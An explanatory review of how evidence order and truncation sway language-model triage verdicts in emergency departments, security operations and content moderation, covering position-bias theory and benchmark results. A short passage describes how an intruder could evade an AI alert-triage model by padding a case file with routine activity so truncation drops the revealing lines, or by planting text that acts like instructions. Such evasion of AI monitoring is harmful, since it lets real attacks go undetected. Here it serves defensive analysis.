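# How input order and truncation affect language model judgments in high-stakes triage

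## What a triage model reads and what it decides

Triage is the sorting of incoming cases by urgency or risk when not all of them can get full attention. In an emergency department, a nurse decides who sees a doctor at once and who can wait. Security teams triage alerts from their monitoring software, and social networks triage posts that users report. Organizations now use large language models for part of this work. These models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. In triage, the continuation is a verdict, meaning the label, score or choice that the model returns for a case. The verdict usually amounts to "act now", "wait" or "dismiss".

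A triage verdict should depend only on the facts of the case, but a language model's verdict can also depend on the order of those facts and on whether other software cut some of them before the model read the input. Earlier triage programs mostly avoided the ordering problem because they worked from a form with fixed fields (age, pulse, blood pressure), whose order makes no difference. However, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of language models in emergency triage, describes how these earlier programs made poor use of free text such as clinical notes. News about "AI triage" often concerns programs other than language models. For example, Cheng (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarizes a study in which nurses using an AI tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care. According to Jikguard's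 *What if AI ran ER triage?*, that tool was not a language model.

Language models have nevertheless reached all three fields. Clinicians in one hospital's emergency department tried a language-model system for decision support, a task closely related to triage, in a four-week pilot. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* reports that the pilot was safe, although clinicians used the system less over time. In security, the software company Elastic released a preview of "AI Workers" that investigate alerts and propose responses, Daws (2026) reported in November in *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams*. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, language models had by June 2026 taken over roughly half of the review requests that once went to people. The company's target for some types of content is more than 90 percent by the end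 of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

### From case file to verdict

Suppose that a company's monitoring software flags an employee's account, and a pipeline collects everything on record about it: three weeks of logins, emails, chat messages, help-desk tickets and server commands. The case file is 40,000 tokens long (tokens are the units of text a model reads), which is equivalent to about 30,000 words of ordinary prose. Nearly all of it is routine. But four or five lines of a log, totaling 150 tokens, or less than 0.4 percent of the file, record that someone used the account to copy the customer database to an outside server and then erased the trace. A reader will escalate the case if they notice those lines and close it if they don't.

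Much of such a file is untrusted input, meaning text whose author may gain from a particular verdict or whose content nobody has checked. The employee wrote the e-mails and chat messages. If an intruder controls the account, the intruder wrote some of them and chose the commands recorded in the log. Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, a paper on keeping small triage models to a sound procedure, assume an opponent of this sort, who controls part of the evidence and wants the investigation to end without a verdict or with a verdict that the activity was harmless. Untrusted input is also found in the other fields. The author of a reported post wrote the text that the model has to judge, and a patient's account of a medical history may be honest but wrong.

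In some systems the model assembles the file itself. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for security operations centers (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organization's networks, in which the model starts from a single alert and must search the surrounding logs. Each search adds to the file, so its order depends partly on where the model happened to look first. Liu and Wang give an example of how much that can matter. A web service reports a burst of failed logins and page errors. It looks like an attack with stolen passwords, but an administration page left open to the public would produce the same symptoms. Looking up the most active source address may return "malicious", which fits three different attacks. A quick query of the page's configuration would show whether the page is open, but an investigator who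 has stopped considering that possibility will never run it.

Next the pipeline truncates the text, cutting it to fit a length limit. Many current models could easily fit the 40,000-token file in their context window, the most tokens a model can read at once, but pipelines often cut it anyway. Operators pay by the token, long inputs take longer to process, and an organization that cannot send its records to an outside provider has to run a smaller model on its own machines. The limit may also be left over from an older model with a shorter window. A description of truncation is useful only if it specifies whether the software keeps the beginning, the end, or both ends without the middle.

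What remains of the file is then combined with instructions that define what counts as urgent and which answers the model may give. Sometimes the operator includes other cases too, either to process a batch in one request or to have the model rank several cases against each other. The model receives all of this as one long sequence of tokens. Markers show where the instructions end and the evidence begins, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and a sentence inside an e-mail can influence the verdict much as an instruction would. The positions of the intruder's text and the operator's rules in the sequence can also affect the result.

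The model then reads the sequence and returns a verdict. In security, this is often one of two words. Emergency departments commonly use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. A verdict can also be a set of probabilities. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category. An operator can use these probabilities to set a margin of error and have the system withhold a decision when it cannot stay within that margin. With a 5 percent margin and only basic information about each person, the best model could decide whether there was an emergency for about half of the users, and the rest would have had to answer more questions.

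Finally, a person or a program acts on the verdict. Tsegai and colleagues describe the first tier of a security operations center, where an analyst or a program either closes an alert or escalates it to a more senior team.

### Three effects of order, and truncation

The order of the material can affect the verdict in three ways. A position effect is a change in the verdict caused by where a passage appears in the input. For example, the model escalates the case file when the lines about the database come first, but closes it when they are in the middle. An arrival-order effect is a change caused by which evidence comes first as a case unfolds. A patient who mentions heartburn and then, a minute later, pain in the left arm gets a less urgent level than one who reports them in the reverse order. A candidate-order effect is a change in a choice caused by the order in which the alternatives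 are listed, as when a model picking the most serious of eight alerts picks a different one after the list is shuffled.

Position and arrival order overlap, since evidence that arrives first usually also appears first in the text. In a position effect, the model has the complete file from the start but may give a passage too little weight. When a case unfolds gradually, the model may already have returned a provisional verdict, or chosen its next question, based on the first few facts. In emergency triage, for example, a nurse asks for the chief complaint (the reason for the visit), then gathers vital signs and history, and the level of urgency should change as the answers come in. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models on conversations of this kind and found that the opening exchange largely determined the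 verdict.

Truncation differs from an order effect because the model never receives the missing text. If the pipeline keeps the first 8,000 tokens of the case file and the decisive passage begins at token 20,000, neither a better model nor a second query will help. With an order effect, the evidence is still in the input, and running the model again with a different order may bring it out. Order also determines what truncation removes. A pipeline that keeps the beginning of a file will keep the oldest records if it sorts them by date and the newest if it sorts them in reverse. An intruder who can guess the truncation rule can exploit it by generating enough routine activity to push the revealing lines past the limit.

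### Misses, false alarms and flips

Three rates describe how often a triage system goes wrong. The miss rate is the share of urgent or harmful cases that the system dismisses. (Many papers report recall instead, which is one minus the miss rate.) The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags. The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes when only the input order changes. A tester can measure it without knowing which verdict was right. But some models return different verdicts on identical input, so the tester has to know how often that happens before attributing flips to the order.

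Tsegai and colleagues used 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to an attack and 1,022 were harmless. A system that dismissed every alert would be right 82 percent of the time but have a miss rate of 100 percent, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of triage. Now imagine a model that dismisses 45 of the attack alerts and flags 51 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate is 20 percent and its false-alarm rate is 5 percent. (These figures are invented, and the miss rate is optimistic. The five common ways of running a model that Tsegai and colleagues compared all missed at least 40 percent.) Suppose the model is run again with the order of the evidence reversed in every case. It now closes 30 attack alerts that it had escalated and escalates 30 that it had closed, and nothing else changes. The miss rate is still exactly 20 percent, even though the verdicts on 60 attack alerts depended on the order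 of the evidence. The flip rate is 4.8 percent over all alerts, but 27 percent among the attack alerts.

False alarms also cause harm. A large security team receives tens of thousands of alerts a day, and almost none are real break-ins. If 10 alerts in 10,000 are real, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent sends the senior team about 500 harmless alerts along with the few real ones, and tired reviewers who skim them can miss a real one. In a hospital, flagging too many patients as urgent takes beds and doctors' time away from others who need them.

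A wrong dismissal still usually does more harm than a wrong escalation, mainly because it is less likely to be caught. When the system escalates a harmless case, somebody looks at it and finds the mistake. When it dismisses a harmful one, often nobody looks again. Liu and Wang call this the most harmful error in alert triage, because the incident closes without a response. Some vendors want to keep dismissed cases away from analysts entirely. In SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026), an Elastic executive says the defining goal is a system in which only validated, real threats reach analysts. Analysts using such a system would not notice a missed threat unless somebody deliberately sampled the closed cases. The mistakes an operator hears about will therefore be mostly false alarms, and the natural response to complaints about those is to make the system dismiss more cases.

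How much worse one kind of error is than the other varies by field. A patient whom the nurse wrongly sends to wait is still in the building and may get a second look. In content moderation, a user whose post is wrongly removed can complain, and Meta (2026) says that people will keep a key role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals by users whose accounts it has disabled. But Meta employees told *The Guardian* that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision fixed, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Where software acts on a verdict without waiting for a person, a false alarm does damage before anyone can catch it. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an agent, sold by the security firm Blackpoint, that contains threats to user accounts on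 its own when its confidence is high. A mistake could lock an innocent employee out.

In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed studies of all kinds of AI-assisted triage. They roughly estimated that across 10,000 emergency department visits, it might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false escalations. Pairing the two low ends and the two high ends gives between three and four extra false escalations for each missed case avoided. Most clinicians would probably accept that tradeoff, but the figures are projections from assumed rates of illness, and nobody has observed them in a hospital.

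The costs determine how suspicious a case has to look before escalation is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the case is truly harmful, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Dismissing the case has an expected cost of *pM*, and escalating it an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Escalation is the cheaper choice whenever

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating a case is 1/51, or about 2 percent. A sensible operator will therefore escalate many cases that are very probably harmless, and a small shift in the model's estimate near the threshold can reverse the decision. Suppose the model puts the flagged account at 3 percent when the lines about the database come first in the file, and at 1 percent when they come in the middle. The case is almost certainly harmless at either estimate, but it goes to an analyst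 at 3 percent and is closed at 1 percent.

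## Why transformers give more weight to the ends of their input

The shift from 3 to 1 percent is hypothetical, but there are structural reasons to expect a shift in that direction. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which often make better use of text near the beginning and end of a long input than of text in the middle. Researchers call this pattern "lost in the middle", or the U-shape, after the curve of performance plotted against position. The left arm of the curve is primacy (extra weight on what comes first) and the right arm is recency (extra weight on what comes last). Two standard parts of a transformer can produce such a curve before any training. Researchers disagree about how much of the curve in a trained model comes from those parts and how much from training.

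### Attention, the causal mask and the residual path

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between positions, while the rest of the layer works on each position separately. To update a position, attention compares a "query" vector at that position with a "key" vector at each position it can draw on, and gives closer matches higher scores. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the information from those positions.

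During training, the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. This would be trivial if it could use later tokens, so a causal mask sets the attention weights on them to zero. The first token can draw only on itself, the second on two tokens, and the last token of a 40,000-token case file on all 40,000. The model computes the first word of its answer from the vector at the last position, so a one-word verdict depends on how much of each passage reaches that vector.

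The causal mask gives more weight to the beginning because early tokens have more routes to the last position. Information from the first token can reach the last one directly or through any token in between, since each of those has averaged in some of it. A token near the end has few later tokens to relay its information. Each additional layer multiplies the number of routes, most of all for the earliest tokens.

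Residual connections favor the end of the input. Each layer adds the result of attention to the vector it receives instead of replacing that vector, so the last token's content can reach the output without passing through attention. Content from any other token has to reach the last position through attention at least once, which averages it with content from other tokens.

### A model small enough to work by hand

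Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, reduced the transformer to these two ingredients. Before training, a network's weights are random. Queries and keys do not match in any systematic way, and attention spreads almost evenly. The token at position *i* then gives a weight of 1/*i* to itself and to each earlier token. Let *M* be the table of these weights (it has nothing to do with the cost of a miss above), and let *I* be the table that leaves every vector as it is. One layer with a residual connection then applies

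*N* = (1 − *a*)*I* + *aM*,

where *a*, between 0 and 1, is the share that goes through attention. To find how much each token influences the last one after *H* layers, multiply *N* by itself until there are *H* copies and read off the bottom row. The entries in that row add up to one.

With four tokens and *a* = 0.5, a single layer looks like this:

| Receiving token | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 | From token 4 |
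|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 |

After one layer, the last token has an advantage but the first does not: tokens 1, 2 and 3 each have an influence of 1/8. Primacy appears with the second layer, because tokens 2 and 3 now carry some of token 1 with them. The influence of token 1 on token 4 is

(1/8 × 1) + (1/8 × 1/4) + (1/8 × 1/6) + (5/8 × 1/8) ≈ 0.26.

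Each product is one route. In the second and third, the information passes through token 2 and token 3 respectively. Token 2 has three routes, which add up to 0.19, and token 3 has two, which add up to 0.16. Token 4 has only the route through itself, which gives 5/8 × 5/8, or 0.39. The four influences are therefore 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39. Without the residual path (*a* = 1), they would be 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, and the last token would have the least influence.

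For long inputs, Chowdhury derived a formula. Let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the input's length. If there is no residual path, influence at *x* is proportional to

(ln 1/*x*)^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!

This curve is flat for a single layer. For two or more layers, it rises without limit toward the beginning of the input and falls to zero at the end. The residual path adds a spike of height (1 − *a*)^*H* at the last token. It also adds many mixed routes, which go through attention in some layers and skip it in others. Chowdhury calls the middle a "dead zone" because of the factorial in the curve's denominator, which is about 2.6 × 10²² for 24 layers. The term exaggerates the problem, because the mixed routes keep the middle far higher than the factorial alone would suggest.

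The spike at the last token depends heavily on *a*. If *a* is 0.1, the last token keeps about 8 percent of the total influence after 24 layers. If *a* is 0.5, it keeps 0.000006 percent, about as much as a token halfway through a 2,048-token input. The model therefore predicts that the end of the input has a strong influence in a deep network only if each layer makes only a small change to its input.

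### Untrained and trained networks

Chowdhury then looked for the curve in Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model with 24 layers, using random weights and inputs of 2,048 tokens. The experiment measured each input position's influence as a gradient, which is how strongly the output at the last position reacts to a tiny change in the vector at that input position. The resulting curve was U-shaped, and its rank correlation with the formula was 0.99, where 1 means both rank the positions identically.

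The curve hardly changed when Chowdhury removed the rotary position encoding, a common way of giving a transformer information about word order. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so that the attention score depends on how far apart the two tokens are. But before training, the queries and keys are random, and rotating them leaves them random. Untrained GPT-2 models, which encode position differently, had the same U-shaped curve.

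The curve remained after training. In a fully trained Qwen2-0.5B, averaged over 200 texts, the ratio between the highest and lowest influence was about 1,000, compared with about 100 in the untrained network. Training also spread the last token's advantage over the final 10 to 15 percent of the input and added sharp local spikes. To find out what caused the spikes, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators. Only the trained network had spikes at the joins. A triage file made up of many short records may well have similar local spikes, so a record's influence could depend on where its own boundaries fall as well as on its place in the whole file.

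Chowdhury also trained a new copy of the network for 100 steps. Spikes appeared within about 50 steps, and the valley became deeper relative to the end. But that run used only 50 documents, so it is weak evidence of what months of training can do. The comparison with the finished model is better evidence, but it covers only one small model and the GPT-2 family.

### From collapse to a U-shape

An earlier theory explained only why transformers give more weight to the start of their input. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed networks with causal attention but no residual connections. They proved that, as layers are added, the first token's share of the influence on every position approaches 100 percent and all other shares shrink exponentially. Limiting each token's attention to a window of recent tokens slows this shift toward the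 first token but does not stop it.

Position encodings have the opposite effect. ALiBi, for example, lowers each attention score in proportion to distance, which favors recent tokens within a layer. Wu and colleagues showed that the most influential token is then about *t* / (e^*m* − 1) positions back, where *t* is the number of layers and *m* is the strength of the penalty. With the strength used in their experiments (*m* = 0.8), this is about 20 tokens back after 24 layers. That token's position moves toward the beginning of the input with more layers and toward the end with a stronger penalty.

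Wu and colleagues left open the problem of why deep trained models do not collapse onto their first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues resolved it in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026, first posted in February) by adding the residual path. They also include position encodings. Their equation for a layer has the same form as Chowdhury's, but *a* can differ between layers, and they estimate it by comparing the size of the attention output with that of the vector it is added to. In their theory, the mask pulls influence toward the beginning, while the residual path and any encoding that favors nearby tokens pull it toward the end. Adding layers forces a collapse only if total mixing grows without limit.

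They tested this on ten trained open models with between 3 and 176 billion parameters, using three collections of text. They scored each prediction by how far its influence would have to move, on average, to match the measured curve, as a fraction of the input's length. The attention-only theory was off by 0.62. Setting *a* to one half in every layer only reduced the error to 0.60, but using the measured values of *a* reduced it to 0.09. Those inputs were 256 tokens long. On 2,048-token Wikipedia texts, the error ranged from 0.04 to 0.16 depending on the model. The results were similar when the researchers blanked out one token at a time instead of using gradients.

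In a more demanding test, Herasimchyk and colleagues made the attention output 20 percent weaker or stronger throughout six models and predicted whether the first and last tenths of the input would gain or lose influence. They got the direction right in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. This makes it unlikely that the theory fits the original curves by accident.

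Chowdhury objects that a theory which takes its mixing rates from trained models cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of learning. This is a fair point, and for models with rotary encoding the theory also takes its average attention patterns from the trained network. But Herasimchyk and colleagues criticize Chowdhury's model because its right arm is only one token wide, whereas the curves in trained models are broad. This difference matters for triage because the last token of a prompt is usually a formatting marker, so an advantage confined to that token would not help any evidence. The broad right arm that could help a log entry near the end of a file appears only in trained networks.

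The mask and the residual path also do not guarantee a U-shape. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) concluded from a mathematical analysis that "neither mechanism alone forces a U-shaped profile", and they could derive the shape only under further conditions. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token counterexample that satisfies their own basic assumptions, in which the first, middle and last tokens have about 2, 84 and 14 percent of the influence.

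### Attention sinks

In trained transformers, the first position also receives a large amount of attention directly. Attention weights must add up to one, so even when nothing in the input is relevant to a layer, the weight has to go somewhere, and it usually goes to the first token. This is called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that in one model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7 percent of the attention on average, and 83 percent in one layer.

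The causal mask helps explain why the attention sink forms at the first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. This makes the first token a stable place for surplus attention weight. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key vector is unusually short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough to give the token a high attention score.

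Chowdhury argues that geometry forces a network to have sinks before training makes use of them. That seems too strong, because each layer of an untrained network spreads its attention evenly. Influence builds up at the beginning of the input over many layers, but no single layer has a sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) instead describes sinks as something models learn because they are useful. Repeated averaging would make the vectors increasingly alike, and placing weight on an uninformative token reduces the mixing. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports the same concentration outside transformers, in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information forward in a running state and has no standard attention.

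The first token, where the attention sink forms, is normally a marker for the start of the text with no meaning of its own, and in a triage prompt the operator's instructions often come next. A sink therefore does not mean that the first piece of evidence has more influence on the verdict, and a chart of attention weights is a poor guide to which records affected it.

### Training data and position encodings

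The main rival explanation is that models learn the U-shape because their training tasks reward it. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, while those that had to recall only the last one to seven words did better on words near the end. When the researchers trained GPT-2 on both tasks together, its recall became U-shaped.

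Their results suggest that architecture may also matter. A recurrent network, which also processes text from left to right, showed primacy on the whole-list task. T5, whose encoder lets every token draw on all the others, did not. Disabling the layers with strong attention sinks removed the primacy effect and lowered recall of the whole list, but made no significant difference to recall of the last few words. The Llama model recalled nearly every word regardless of position, although it tended to start its recall from either end of the list. On this evidence, primacy requires both left-to-right processing and a task that rewards recall of the whole input, while training a model to recall the most recent words is enough to produce recency.

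Wu and colleagues found something similar in small attention-only networks that had to look up one of eight labeled items. When the right item was equally likely to be in any position during training, deeper networks favored the beginning. The U-shape appeared only when the training data put the answer at the beginning or the end. Writers often put important information in those places, so models may learn the same bias from ordinary text, though Wu and colleagues leave this question open.

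Position encodings also matter more after training than Chowdhury's experiment might suggest. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) traced recency bias in Llama and GPT-J to the effect of position encodings on attention scores. In all ten combinations of model and dataset, reducing that effect made accuracy depend less on the order of the worked examples in the prompt. Chowdhury dismisses adjustments to rotary encoding as treating a symptom, but the evidence for that comes from networks in which the encoding could not yet have had an effect.

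### Influence and accuracy

A gradient measures how much the output changes in response to a tiny change in the input, not whether the model finds and uses a fact. The lines about the copied database could be in a position that has little influence on average and still decide the verdict, because their content matches what the model was instructed to look for. In a trained network, a good match between query and key can direct attention to a passage anywhere in the file. Chowdhury's formula omits this mechanism because it is negligible before training. Neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues claims to predict accuracy, and none of the models they tested is among today's strongest.

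Further training on long texts can also improve a model's use of the middle of its input. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Tencent's open model Hunyuan-A13B through such training. At first, with inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model did worst when the relevant passage lay between 30 and 80 percent of the way through. The training substantially reduced that weakness.

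The best position can even differ between models of the same family. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved an identical block of worked examples around the prompts of ten trained models. Putting it at the start usually worked best, as a theory of primacy would suggest. On a set of arithmetic problems, however, moving the block from the start to after the question cut the share of improved answers from 42 to 11 percent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and raised it from 21.5 to 88 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version. An operator who relies on the theory alone and moves the most important evidence to the top of every file could therefore make some models perform worse.

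## How the position of decisive evidence changes detection in long input

In *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*, Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models were most accurate when it came first or last. In the worst positions, accuracy was up to about 20 percentage points lower, with inputs of no more than about 6,000 tokens.

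Later researchers could not always reproduce the dip. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a small rerun with one model, 40 questions and 20 documents per question, in which accuracy again varied with position. But some tests with inputs of around 100,000 tokens showed no dip. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) proposed that results differ because the effect of position depends on how much of the model's context window the input fills. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and put a short relevant passage first, in the middle or last among irrelevant text. The dip was strongest when the input filled no more than half the window. In longer inputs, putting the passage first no longer helped but putting it last still did,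 so accuracy improved as the passage moved toward the end. The 40,000-token case file would fill less than a third of a 128,000-token window, so it falls in the range where the dip was strongest.

Veseli and colleagues also asked two questions about each passage, one that could be answered from a single stated fact and one that required an inference using that fact. When a model got the fact right, the passage's position had little effect on whether it got the inference right. The dip therefore seems to occur mostly because models fail to find the passage, rather than because they fail to reason about it.

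### When the question moves too

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) reports the largest position effects in recent models. The researchers placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the very end of inputs of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The surrounding text was other problems with worked solutions, other problems without answers, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. They tested nine models, with 50 problems in each condition. The models usually solved more than 90 percent of the problems placed at the end. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle of a 64,000-token input.

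| Model | Among worked problems | Among unanswered problems | Among unrelated prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | −32 | −54 | not reported |
| GLM-5.1 (newer) | +2 | −50 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | −4 | −18 | not reported |
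| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | +2 | −34 | not reported |

When the task was surrounded by worked problems, three of the four newer models stayed within 6 points of their accuracy with the task at the end. When the surrounding problems were unanswered, all four lost between 16 and 56 points across the three lengths. A developer who tested only with worked problems would largely miss this drop. With fifty problems per condition, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of up to 14 points, so the small differences in the table mean little, but the large ones are far too big to be chance.

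But these figures do not measure how often a model overlooks evidence, because the question moved along with the evidence. When the problem is in the middle, thousands of tokens of other problems follow it, and the model may answer one of those instead. The errors suggest that this often happened. Among the first five models, 76 percent of the wrong answers in the middle condition matched the correct answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22 percent when the problem came last. For Qwen at 8,000 tokens with worked problems, every wrong answer matched the last problem in the input. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that distraction by other questions may describe some of their results better than position does.

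They also gave the models a second copy of the problem. At 8,000 tokens, with a copy added at the end, all nine models scored within 4 points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. Putting both copies in the middle helped some models a lot (Kimi k2.5 went from 40 to 92 percent) but did not help Qwen, which stayed at 4 percent. At 64,000 tokens, adding a copy at the end fully restored accuracy for two of the four models tested and left the other two 10 and 12 points short. The models could evidently still solve the problems. The test does not separate the effect of late position from the effect of repetition, and the second copy repeated the question as well as the facts.

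In most triage prompts, the operator's question stays in a fixed place and only the position of the evidence varies. MiMo-v2-Flash's 88-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of how many attacks the model would miss in the middle of a case file. The drop is more relevant to prompts that ask about one alert in a batch, where the model could return a verdict on the wrong alert. It also applies to untrusted input that contains questions or requests, as e-mails and chat messages usually do.

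### When only the evidence moves

In *General Decision Models* (October 2026), Duan, Lin and colleagues come closer to the triage case. Their main subject is Jev, a commercial model of the kind Bontrup tested, which gives probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. They compared it with two large language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on questions whose answer depended on one sentence hidden in 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of other text. The question stayed in the same position. They divided the text into five equal parts and grouped the questions by which part contained the supporting sentence. All three models were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle, where Jev answered 80.4 percent correctly.

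Limiting a model to a few possible verdicts therefore did not protect it from the dip. Duan and colleagues also found that Jev's probabilities were overconfident. On 100 problems with four options and known odds, Jev always picked the most likely option but gave it 89 percent on average, when the correct figure was 36 percent. That left about 11 percent for the other three options together, instead of 64. An operator who escalates everything above 2 percent could miss cases because the model gives the less likely verdict a probability below that threshold, even if it ranks the verdicts correctly.

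Other studies that vary the position of the evidence disagree about the shape of the curve. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters at four input lengths, with evidence in ten positions. Evidence in the last tenth of the input helped the models most, while evidence at the beginning helped about as little as evidence in the middle. When two of the models received only the retrieved evidence, they used it almost completely at every length. This fits the conclusion of Veseli and colleagues that the difficulty lies in finding the passage. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on United Nations reports of up to 128,000 tokens. In one task, the models had to choose the sentence missing from a report. They made the most errors when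 the gap was early in the report and fewer as it moved toward the end.

Results from real medical records are less clear. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026) took questions that clinicians had asked about patients' records and located each answer on the patient's timeline. Accuracy was highest, at 59.5 percent, when the answer lay 20 to 30 percent of the way through, and lowest, at 37.6 percent, at 70 to 80 percent. Basu presents this 21.9-point gap as a U-shaped effect, but neither position is at an edge or in the center. Accuracy averaged 43.2 percent over the middle 40 percent of the record and 45.2 percent elsewhere. The study also left each answer in its original place, so each position had different questions, and some may have been harder. Comparing the best of ten groups with the worst would produce a sizable gap even if position had no effect.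 The models were also old, consisting of versions of GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window and several small open models. The study is weak evidence for a dip in accuracy in the middle of patient records, though it does not rule one out.

### Closed models with little or no effect

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, found almost no position effect in two strong closed models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model read ten short experimental results and estimated the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. Nine results were neutral, and one strongly supported the hypothesis. The researchers placed the supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth and changed nothing else. They used 768 such sets.

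The study measures shifts in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which 10 decibans multiply the odds by ten. For GPT-5.6-Sol, putting the strong result first instead of later changed the estimate by −0.03 decibans, with a margin of error that includes zero. For Claude Opus 5, the change was −0.27 decibans, which lowers the odds by about 6 percent, so the result had slightly more effect when it came later. The hypothetical shift from 3 to 1 percent for the flagged account is a threefold change in the odds, or about 4.9 decibans. A shift as small as Opus 5's would reverse the verdict only in cases very close to the threshold.

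However, ten short items are a much easier test than a 40,000-token file. The figures are also averages, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

The model with the largest shift in the same experiment, +1.01 decibans, was one that Igoe and colleagues had trained to return a score without writing anything. It gave odds about 26 percent higher when the strong result came first. This model also made the best forecasts overall, so a model can forecast well and still be affected by order. In two pairs of otherwise identical models, the one that wrote out its reasoning before answering favored the first position less, by about half a deciban. The difference was clear in one pair and barely distinguishable from chance in the other.

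For much longer inputs, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports scores by length but not by position. It counts an answer as correct only if the model also identifies the evidence for it. When one passage was enough, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 percent at every length up to a million characters (very roughly 250,000 tokens), so it had no weak position among those tested. GPT-5 never fell below 94 percent. When the answer required two connected pieces of information, Gemini 3 Flash scored 93 percent at a million characters and GPT-5 scored 81 percent. Many attacks are visible only through such a connection. For example, a login from a new country and a large file copy may each look routine until someone notices that both involve the same account.

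### Harmful sentences among harmless ones

A content moderator, like a security analyst, has to notice anything harmful, whereas in question answering the question usually indicates what to look for. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) mixed harmful and harmless sentences, mostly from social media, into numbered lists and asked the model for the numbers of the harmful ones. The harmful sentences came from one collection each of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. The experiments varied the position, share and explicitness of the harmful sentences and the length of the input, one at a time, and repeated each setting 128 times with different random selections. They used versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which were small and already somewhat old when the study appeared.

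The clearest result came from dilution, which means adding harmless text around a fixed amount of harmful text. With more harmless sentences, the models found fewer of the harmful ones, and a larger share of the sentences they flagged were harmless. The total number flagged stayed close to the true number of harmful sentences even when the models flagged the wrong ones, so a moderator who checked only the totals would not notice the errors. The models seem to have estimated the amount of harmful content reasonably well without locating it reliably.

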